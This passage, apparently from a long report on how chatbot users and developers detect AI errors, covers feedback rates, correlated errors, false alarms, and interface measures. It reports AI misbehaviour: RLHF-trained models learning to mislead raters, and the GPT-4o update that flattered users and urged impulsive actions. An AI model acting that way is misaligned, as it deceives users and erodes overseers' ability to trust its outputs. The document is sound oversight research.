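The first row gives a rough upper limit on the share of errors that users report. If 10% of turns contained an error, and every rating was a complaint about one, the ratings would have flagged only 6% of the errors (0.6 / 10). None of the rows measures that share directly, because many of the answers were presumably fine.

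Extracting the feedback automatically is also hard. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' program flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were genuine feedback, and missed 43 of the 101 they had found by hand. Some feedback is not about an error. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found feedback in more than half of users' later messages in long conversations, but they counted requests such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which a user might make after forgetting to ask for labels the first time.

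A better measure for oversight would be the share of errors that users react to. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. In the study, Claude Opus 4.6 labeled 100,000 WildChat conversations and flagged some kind of failure in 62,557. Users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these, clear signs in 12%, and mixed signs in 9%.

The 79% probably overstates how often users miss a failure. Most of the conversations were a single request and answer, so there was no later message in which the user could have complained. In longer conversations the figure was 50%. Users may also have noticed the problem and left without saying so, and abrupt endings were the most common pattern among the silent failures. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) treats quitting as a coarse sign of a poor reply, though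 users also quit when they have what they needed.

Potts and Sudhof then had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. The failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible. This is good evidence that the models improved but little evidence about users, since the people who wrote the prompts never saw the new answers.

### What the feedback is about

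Users don't always rate accurate answers higher. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), participants rated answers to questions about problems such as stalking by phone. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and those that experts considered flawed. Complaints may also be about something other than accuracy. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) sorted 621 complaints about AI voice assistants and found that 57% mentioned problems with conversational style, such as long-winded answers, while 6% concerned errors with tools and connected services.

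People who know the subject seem to give better feedback. Users of the AI paper reviewer were presumably often judging comments on their own work, and a language model attributed 71% of their downvotes to false alarms, nitpicks or unreasonable demands. Even so, their clicks on "resolved" were ambiguous. They marked 41% of the downvoted comments this way, compared with 24% of the upvoted ones, apparently because some used the button to dismiss comments they disagreed with.

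Praise can mislead a developer too. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a chatbot for going along with requests it should have refused. They also found that training models on what users had complained about helped on short test questions but not on longer, harder ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had better results from training on feedback. A human judge preferred their trained models' answers in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons, but the comparisons were with models that had no training as assistants, a weak baseline.

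### The comparison with drug side effects

For decades, doctors and others have sent regulators reports of suspected drug side effects, but most side effects go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated the share of side effects that went unreported. The median estimate was 94%, and it was still 85% for specific serious reactions to particular drugs.

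The 94% includes both side effects that nobody recognised and those that a doctor recognised but didn't report. The remaining 6% is therefore comparable to the output of the whole detection chain (2% in the invented example at the start), not to the share of chatbot answers that get a thumbs-down.

Regulators can still find new harms this way, because they compare proportions instead of counting cases. Suppose that 20 of 200 reports about a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% of reports about other drugs. The ratio is

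(20 / 200) / 0.01 = 10

which is a good reason to investigate. If doctors report only 6% of side effects of every kind, all the counts shrink together and the ratio stays at 10. It doesn't prove that the drug is to blame, and it can mislead if, for example, a news story prompts doctors to report liver failure more than other problems.

A developer could do the same with complaints. If 4% of complaints about a new model concern invented menu options, up from 1% for the old model, something has probably changed, even if most users never complain.

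However, the method can't reveal an error that nobody reports, and users could rarely report some kinds of error because they blame themselves. Drug reports usually name the drug, but most court decisions about invented citations in lawyers' filings don't name the AI tool. Chatbots also change often, so a complaint needs to record which version the person was using.

### Training on approval

Developers also use ratings to train models, and this can make errors harder to notice. Suppose that users give a thumbs-up to a share *a* of the answers that seem fine to them and a smaller share *b* of the answers they recognise as wrong. If *e* is the error rate and *d* is the share of errors that users both notice and blame on the system, then

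approval = *a* − (*a* − *b*) × *e* × *d*

Training can raise approval by making fewer errors (lower *e*) or by making errors that users don't catch (lower *d*). Take *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1. A chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, with users catching half its errors, gets

0.8 − 0.7 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.765

while one that is wrong 15% of the time, with users catching a fifth, gets

0.8 − 0.7 × 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.779

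So training on approval alone would favour the second chatbot, although it makes 50% more errors than the first. Users who blame themselves contribute to this, because they think the answer was fine and they misused it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model by rewarding answers that people are expected to prefer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) had people with limited time judge a model's answers before and after this training. The model got no better at the tasks but became better at convincing people. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 for programming.

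### The sycophancy rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI writes that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that it can favour agreeable answers. The new signal was one of several changes, including some to ChatGPT's memory, that each looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings therefore probably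 contributed to the sycophancy but may not have caused it alone.

Before the launch, the new model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in A/B tests with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh these impressions against the good test results. It launched the model anyway, and later called this "the wrong call".

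The A/B tests were a weak check for excessive agreeableness because they measured thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers, and usage. If training on approval has made a model too agreeable, users will tend to rate it well, which makes the training look successful.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and monitored early use, including user feedback, over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, so user feedback may also have helped to expose the problem. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its user forum, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on "short-term feedback". It has since promised to block launches over problems like this even when A/B tests look good, and to let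 some volunteers try models before release.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The share of thumbs-up ratings was above average in conversations where users appeared to have adopted a false belief because of the chatbot. It was well below average where they had acted on its advice in ways that didn't fit their values, often with signs of regret. The formula predicts this, since users marked the chatbot down when they recognised a problem. But AI classifiers sorted the conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more accurate answer.

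Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard preference model, which developers use during training to score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't substantially change how often answers did things like validate a dubious claim or make a personal decision for the user. Training on human preferences therefore doesn't necessarily make this problem worse, though the preference model didn't fix it in this test.

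### Comparing experiences in public

Ordinary users have sometimes found faults that developers missed. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) call this "everyday algorithm auditing". In one of their cases, which began in 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatically cropped photo previews seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. People posted test images, varied the positions of the faces and other details, and compared the results. Twitter later found a small bias in the same direction in its own tests, and in 2021 it began showing photos uncropped in its phone apps.

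Some hotel guests on Booking.com similarly used their written reviews to warn other travellers after noticing that the site displayed higher scores than their own ratings implied (Eslami et al., 2017).

In both cases, users could see the fault without understanding the algorithm. Comparing experiences could also reduce self-blame, for example when someone learns that ten strangers couldn't find the zigzag option either. However, anyone could repeat the Twitter test and see the result, while a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, and a crowd of non-experts may not recognise bad tax advice.

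Public blame is often vaguer than these tests. Many scholars have also dismissed blaming an AI as scapegoating, because it can shield the people who built or deployed it. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) agree that an AI system can't be morally responsible, but argue that blaming it can still help diagnose what went wrong. They distinguish three kinds of complaint. "I don't know how it works" points to a lack of transparency, "I couldn't change what it decided" to a lack of human control, and "it should never allow that to happen" to a breach of moral or safety standards. Institutions can then look for the people whose decisions led to each problem.

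This is a sensible way to sort complaints, but Killoran and Park propose it without testing whether it finds problems faster. It could also lead to the wrong remedy. A confused user may have run into an ordinary error, and explaining the system better might just make them trust it more, as happened in the experiments with soldiers hidden in terrain.

A lack of complaints can be misleading too. Killoran and Park describe a lawsuit alleging that the US insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny care and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made the decisions. If the allegations are true, the low rate of appeals helped the errors continue.

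### Incident reports under EU law

The EU's AI Act makes companies mainly responsible for reporting incidents. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must report serious incidents to national authorities. The provider generally has 15 days after learning of an incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident is widespread or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026. Under Article 55, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must also track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office.

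A "serious incident" means death or serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A case like the bromide poisoning might qualify if the chatbot's answer led to it and the system fell under these rules, but an invented menu option would not. The deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, which may depend on a user complaining.

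Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority, even if they haven't been harmed. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article doesn't entitle the user to a remedy or a correction. The user also has to connect a bad answer with a breach of the law, which is harder than recognising that the answer was wrong. For most everyday errors, the thumbs-down button is more practical.

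## What many users can detect together

Distributed oversight depends on at least one user reporting each error. Suppose that *N* users meet an error and each reports it with probability *p*, whatever the others do. Then

P(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each user independently has an illustrative 2% chance of reporting an error (*p* = 0.02), the probability of at least one report is 0.18 for 10 users, 0.87 for 100, and practically 1 for 1,000.

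The formula has worked well elsewhere. In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) fitted a version of it to 11 studies of design faults in software and phone services. On average, one test user or evaluator had a 31% chance of finding a given fault. At that rate, five people together would find about 84% of the faults.

But a usability test has an experimenter watching. If a participant gets lost in a menu and mutters that they're hopeless with computers, the experimenter still sees the problem with the menu. When the PowerPoint novice does the same at home, nobody finds out about the fault.

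### Errors that every novice misses

The calculation with *p* = 0.02 treats all errors as equally easy to report. Suppose instead that 70% of errors are invisible to every non-expert, and that users report each of the other 30% with probability 0.067. The average is still 0.30 × 0.067 ≈ 0.02, but the share of errors that get at least one report is now very different (all values are illustrative):

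| Users who meet each error | All errors equally easy to report | 70% of errors invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Detection can't exceed 30%, however many users there are. A trial with ten users would hardly show the difference, and by the time it matters, the developer may be relying on users to catch errors.

These correlated misses include errors that nobody notices, such as a missing warning, and errors that everybody notices but explains away, as beginners may do with the zigzag option.

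The complaints themselves may not reveal that anything is missing. Nielsen and Landauer give a way to estimate the total number of faults from how much two people's findings overlap. Say that there are 1,000 errors and that every user meets all of them. In the example with invisible errors, one user reports 20.1 on average, and two users together report 38.85 different ones. Their method then gives

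estimated *p* = 2 − 38.85 / 20.1 ≈ 0.067

estimated total = 20.1 / 0.067 = 300

So the developer would conclude that there are 300 errors, find all of them with a few hundred users, and never suspect the other 700.

A limit this sharp is unrealistic, because a very large crowd includes some people who know the subject. If one user in 10,000 would report an "invisible" error, then 1,000 users would catch it only about 10% of the time, but 100,000 would almost certainly catch it. This is the best argument for relying on large numbers of users when an error reaches very many people. The argument is weaker when the people who would recognise an error don't ask the question that produces it. A toxicologist would object to replacing table salt with bromide, but probably has no reason to ask a chatbot for a salt substitute.

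### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic result about pooling judgements comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who in 1785 considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers. If each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and independently of the others, a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority verdict, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority verdict is right about 65% of the time with three voters and about 98% of the time with 101.

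Unlike voting, error reporting can work even if users are wrong more often than right, because the developer needs only one good report. But the independence condition matters just as much for reporting as for voting.

Private chats don't guarantee that users' judgments are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts or circumstances. Two strangers who read the same fluent wrong answer have a common reason to believe it. They may also both believe that a computer wouldn't make things up, and if they search the web, they may find the same misleading page.

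Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call voter independence "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups are more accurate than small ones but remain fallible. In a version that the encyclopedia describes, as a group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. The 30% limit in the example arises for the same reason, because adding people removes only the mistakes they don't share.

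Majority voting can make shared mistakes worse. On a misleading question where each person is right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 independent voters is right about 2% of the time. This makes it risky for a developer to treat ratings as votes. If an answer gets 95 thumbs-up and five thumbs-down, the five could be the only people who know the subject.

For averages, such as a mean rating, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that a correlated group is worth. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two members' errors, then

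effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an extreme case of correlated errors. Ten forecasting agents that all ran the same model had an error correlation of about 0.68, so they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent working alone. People surely differ more than copies of a model do, but even with a correlation of 0.1, a million users would be equivalent to only about ten independent ones, because the effective number approaches 1 / *ρ* as *N* grows.

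Pooling people's judgments also helps little unless they have some skill at the task. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust ...*, asked people whether articles came from a human or an AI. Four people with little experience of AI writing were confident but close to guessing, flagging 57% of the AI-written articles and about 52% of the human-written ones. Five people who often used AI for writing did far better, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. One of the five caught none of the 30 articles in the hardest batch, but the majority caught all 30 because the other four didn't share that person's blind spot.

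### Errors with a single witness

The pooling formula counts users who encounter the same error. Thousands may encounter a mistake about PowerPoint's menus, but only one may encounter a mistake about their own lease, symptoms or kitchen ingredients, and then the chance of a report is just *p*.

Even people who ask the same thing may not see the same mistake. In the study by Bean and colleagues, two people described a brain bleed in very similar words, but only one got bad advice, so the other had no mistake to report.

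The developer can't easily fill this gap by reading chats. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes Anthropic's explanation of some faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. The company said its tests had missed the problems users were reporting, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users hadn't sent in as feedback. Those rules protect users who share private information, such as their symptoms, but they also mean that if only one user encounters an error, the developer may not learn of it unless that user notices and reports it.

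Errors specific to each user can still have a common cause. A thousand patients might each get different bad advice because a chatbot doesn't ask about other symptoms. The developer could pool their experiences, but only if somebody recognises that a complaint about headache advice and a complaint about rash advice describe the same fault. The patients can't recognise this themselves, since each sees only one conversation.

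### False alarms

More reports also mean more mistaken ones. Take a million answers, of which 1% are wrong, and suppose that users report 2% of the wrong answers and 0.5% of the correct ones. These values are illustrative. Then

reports of wrong answers = 10,000 × 0.02 = 200

reports of correct answers = 990,000 × 0.005 = 4,950

genuine share = 200 / 5,150 ≈ 0.04

Users in this example have some skill, because they are four times as likely to report a wrong answer as a correct one. But there are 99 times as many correct answers as wrong ones, so most reports are about correct answers. If staff spend five minutes on each report, they will need about 430 hours to find 200 errors.

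Encouraging people to report more doesn't raise the share of reports that are genuine. If a new button doubles both reporting rates, staff find twice as many errors but also read twice as many reports, and only 4% are still genuine. The share falls as the system improves. If 0.1% of answers are wrong instead of 1%, only 20 of 5,015 reports are genuine.

Something similar has happened with reports of security flaws. Some software projects run a "bug bounty", which pays outsiders who report such flaws. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), curl, a tool for transferring data, permanently closed its bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. The cause was different, because the people submitting reports had money to gain and chatbot users don't, but the burden on the people reading them was much the same.

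Automated checks have the same problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), which studies AI models that grade the output of an educational product, reports that once real failures become rare, a false-alarm rate as low as 1% is enough for false alarms to far outnumber them.

### Grouping similar reports

A developer can do better by comparing complaints before reading them one by one. Suppose that 1,000 people ask how to make a shape zigzag and the AI tells all of them to use the invented menu option. At the same illustrative rates, about 20 will report it. If the answer had been correct, about five would have complained anyway. If people complain independently, the chance of getting 20 or more complaints when five are expected is less than one in a million. Because the complaints are all about the same answer, staff also need to check it only once.

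Grouping helps much less with rare questions. If ten people ask, the developer can expect 0.2 reports when the answer is wrong and 0.05 when it is right, and will usually receive none either way. The developer also needs to know how many people asked, since a very popular question will attract many complaints even if the answer is right.

Many users can also report the same correct answer as an error. If a chatbot correctly names the Champawat tigress as the deadliest individual man-eater, for example, many may complain that the answer should be the mosquito. Users' correlated mistakes therefore hide real errors and make some correct answers look wrong. Many complaints about an answer are a good reason to check it, but they don't prove it wrong.

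Software companies already group reports on a large scale. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) describes an Android app that produces about 300,000 crash reports a day. The reporting system merges them into about 3,000 groups, and about 800 of these are serious enough for further analysis. Crash reports are easier to group than complaints, because the app sends them automatically and they record where in the code it failed. A complaint such as "It told me to click on something that isn't there" is harder to match with one such as "the animation thing doesn't work".

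Grouping similar cases can also reveal a shared problem when nobody has complained. *Taxi* (2026) describes a tool that sorts records of what AI agents did. In one case it grouped near-identical login failures that were all caused by one cancelled access key. People looking at one run at a time might have treated each failure as a separate nuisance and worked around it. Novices do something similar when they each rephrase their question until something works. The developer might find these unreported problems in their chat logs, if allowed to analyse them.

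### Two crowds that found real problems

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. The researchers sent them fake phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files, and the company gave its staff a button for reporting suspicious messages. Individual employees were unreliable. About 32% clicked on a link or attachment in at least one fake email. Those who used computers most reported 22% of the fakes they received, while specialised users reported only 7.6%.

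As a group, the employees detected phishing well. The researchers estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, probably including one within five minutes. In the last five months, employees submitted 918 reports of real phishing. By looking for similar emails, the researchers linked these reports to 252 large campaigns with 28,830 emails in total.

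The false alarms were manageable. Of 7,191 reports about emails that weren't part of the experiment, 82% concerned harmless messages, spam or unwanted newsletters. A second automatic filter dealt with most reports, so the company's staff had to judge about one and a half emails a day.

A crowd can detect phishing more easily than chatbot errors. Attackers send nearly the same email to many people, so many can report it and their reports are easy to match. Employees have heard that some emails are traps, and they are unlikely to blame themselves for a strange request for their password. The company also had a filter that was usually right about which emails were dangerous. A developer could have a second AI model check complaints about a chatbot, but that model might make the same mistake as the chatbot.

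In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes. One was a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning after a user had left a session idle for more than an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of testing.

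Users noticed the problems, but identifying the causes took weeks. The changes affected different users at different times, so the combined complaints looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It resolved the last fault on 20 April, and credits users who sent feedback through the tool or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. Many of these users were presumably programmers, who know what a useful bug report looks like. A beginner whose chatbot had become forgetful might instead have decided that their own instructions were confusing.

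### Where people and models make different mistakes

People can add to oversight only if they catch some errors that the AI misses. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often they do, using 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some questions asked whether an AI assistant was being deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Others tested factual and cultural knowledge. Three people answered each question separately, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

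Without help, the committees were right on 62.5% of questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. They often failed on different questions. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all questions, and Sonnet was right and the committees wrong on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%.

In the robot task, the committees were more cautious than Sonnet. When instructions named specific objects and actions, the committees correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that the committees accepted. But the committees also wrongly refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted, and accepted only one safe instruction that Sonnet refused.

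The mistakes still overlapped a good deal. If people and Sonnet had erred independently, the committees would have been right where Sonnet was wrong on

0.625 × 0.347 ≈ 0.217

or nearly 22% of questions, not 12.7%. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41. Between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash it was 0.60, so people were a more independent check on either model than the other model was.

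*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, in the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that judges tend to fail together just because some questions are harder than others, so such figures don't prove that the models copied each other or learned from the same mistakes. Whatever the cause, correlated errors make one chatbot less useful for checking another.

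Voting helped in some tasks and not in others. On held-out questions, going from single raters to committees of three raised accuracy from 60.2% to 71.0% in the test of cultural knowledge and from 71.2% to 80.4% in a test of facts. It made almost no difference when people had to guess which reply a user preferred (47.0% for single raters, 46.1% for committees). On the robot task, single raters were right 82.9% of the time. By Condorcet's formula, three independent raters that accurate would reach 92%, but the committees reached only 84.7%. Some instructions probably misled most people, so adding raters didn't help with those.

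### When people see the AI's answer first

Other participants had help from a model. In one version, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In another, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| Help from the model | All questions | Questions the model got wrong | Questions the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
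| Sonnet suggested answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | 76% → 84% |
| Gemini split up the task | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | 78% → 89% |

Committees with help did better on questions the model had right and much worse on those it had wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed. People can correct the model only on the questions it gets wrong. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but one of its other suggestions was right, people seldom picked the right one. In the deception task, they did so in 11% of the cases where they chose from the list.

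Shi and colleagues don't claim that the help caused these differences. They ran each version as a separate study, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. Some groups were also small, with only 11 people judging the robot tasks without help. The models were scored on answers they gave on their own, sometimes with web search, which the versions that helped people lacked. Better-designed help might preserve more of people's corrections.

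If the pattern is real, it is a problem for distributed oversight. Chatbot users nearly always see the AI's answer before forming their own, so they probably resemble the participants who had help. The AI's answer would then be a common cause of their mistakes. The participants were also paid raters, so even fewer corrections from ordinary users would reach a developer.

Users know their own situation, which gives them one advantage over these raters. In one item, someone had asked whether music can have bad effects on hormones. Two replies were almost identical, but one ended by asking about a film the person had watched. Three raters without help chose that reply, the same one the person who asked had chosen. Sonnet suggested that the question about the film seemed out of place, and all three raters who saw this suggestion chose the other reply. Their choice wasn't unreasonable, since they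 couldn't see the earlier conversation, but the person who asked would have known whether there had been a film.

Even good human judgements are useful only if the developer can recognise them. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures for choosing between the human answer and the model's. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points lower than always using whichever of the two was more accurate overall. Agreement among the three raters was a weak guide to whether they were right, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

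## Measures that help users catch errors

Developers can try to improve the judgements they get from users by changing what people see next to an answer, teaching them where a system tends to fail, or making errors easier to report. Researchers have mostly tested ways to help people notice errors. Ways to help people identify the cause of an error and report it have been tested less and are more often only proposals.

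### Warnings

The simplest measure is a written warning. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three short cases that each fitted two diagnoses. After choosing one, students read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

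This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. The cases were ambiguous, so there was no clear error to catch. The students also gave the advice only about half the weight that people usually give an adviser, so a warning had little trust to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with the warning halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them.

A different warning did better in one of two tasks. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 online workers answer hard logic questions and estimate quantities in photos, such as the number of jellybeans. Participants then read advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. On the logic questions, half the advice was wrong. These are the results when it contradicted a participant's first answer:

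| Version of the advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

The disclaimer told people to check the information and adapt it to their problem, because the model might not know their context. It was the only version that significantly improved how well people separated good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. With this many comparisons, one modest improvement could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues also caution that a fixed warning may stop working once people are used to it.

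A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check, and they can't check them all. Yazan and colleagues cite research that found a claim worth checking in 88% of the utterances in information-seeking conversations.

### A button that checks the answer

Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* compared a warning with a tool that did some of the checking. The 477 participants were told they were testing a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some participants saw only a small warning icon. Others had a button that checked whether evidence backed the answer, which some were required to click and some could choose to click. A fourth group had neither the icon nor the button.

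People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational, and the icon did not counter this effect. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those with a choice clicked it.

People who choose to check may already be more sceptical, so the compulsory button is a fairer test of whether checking changes people's minds. But the assistant gave only false information, so the experiment can't show whether the button would also reduce trust in correct answers. Outside the experiment, the button would also need a reliable way to check the assistant's answers.

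### Sources, explanations and quoted evidence

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both right and wrong answers. They gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI system answered every question, and the researchers varied what came with its answer:

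| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Agreement with wrong answers shown on their own was high because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links alone made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. People also spent about half a minute longer on a wrong answer when it came with links.

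Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and those who did still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources were generally accurate. Kim and colleagues also found that people agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70%, against 83% for consistent explanations). They didn't test software that points out such contradictions, but it might help.

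In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) went further and showed people the evidence directly. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Paid raters then judged sentences written by Google's Gemini while seeing different parts of the fact-checker's output. The main results concern the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It judged 60.5% of these correctly, while raters without help judged 69.3% correctly.

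Search results and quotations raised the raters' accuracy to 73.3%. On sentences where the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%, and where the verdict was wrong, it didn't fall. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was right (86%) but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Adding the confidence score didn't prevent this, even though every score in this set was 62% or lower. Shi and colleagues likewise found that raters with AI help corrected fewer of the model's errors.

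When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, the raters had become better at the task and the quotations no longer helped them. The version with reasoning, verdict and confidence score now made them less accurate overall. Quotations might help ordinary users for longer, because they get less practice at checking facts. But the raters were paid to judge each sentence, and the unclicked links in the other experiment suggest that many users wouldn't read the quotations.

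### Teaching people where a model fails

Users could choose better what to check if they knew where a model tends to go wrong. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) showed 20 people multiple-choice questions and asked whether they would use an AI model for each. The researchers then taught participants about the model's strengths and weaknesses and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting its failures.

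Participants also got worse in four subjects. On questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied lessons that didn't fit. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Everyone received the lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. Sessions took up to 75 minutes, which few chatbot users would accept.

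An earlier study found that similar lessons didn't make people more accurate when they answered questions with a language model's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone can know that a model is probably wrong and still have no better answer. But that person knows enough to report the model's answer as a likely error.

As models improve, there may be fewer error patterns to teach users. In a collection of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues looked for types of problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. They found five such types for GPT-3.5, covering 38% of its errors, but only one for GPT-4o, a stronger model, covering 11%. Lessons written for one model could also mislead users about the next model.

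General training in AI doesn't fully protect people from AI errors either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme, diagnosed fictional patients with optional help from ChatGPT. Those given ChatGPT output with planted errors did significantly worse. Because all 44 had taken the programme, the trial can't show whether the training helped.

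Short, specific descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which such descriptions helped people catch the system's errors in three kinds of task.

### Making people think first

Another approach makes people think before they can accept an answer. Designers call these measures cognitive forcing functions, and borrowed the idea from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt snap judgements.

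Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an influential early test in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used "forcing" designs that slowed them down, for example by making them wait for the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, 64% of people with immediate explanations followed it, compared with 48% of those using the forcing designs. The share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI help picked the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs only partly offset the harm from wrong suggestions.

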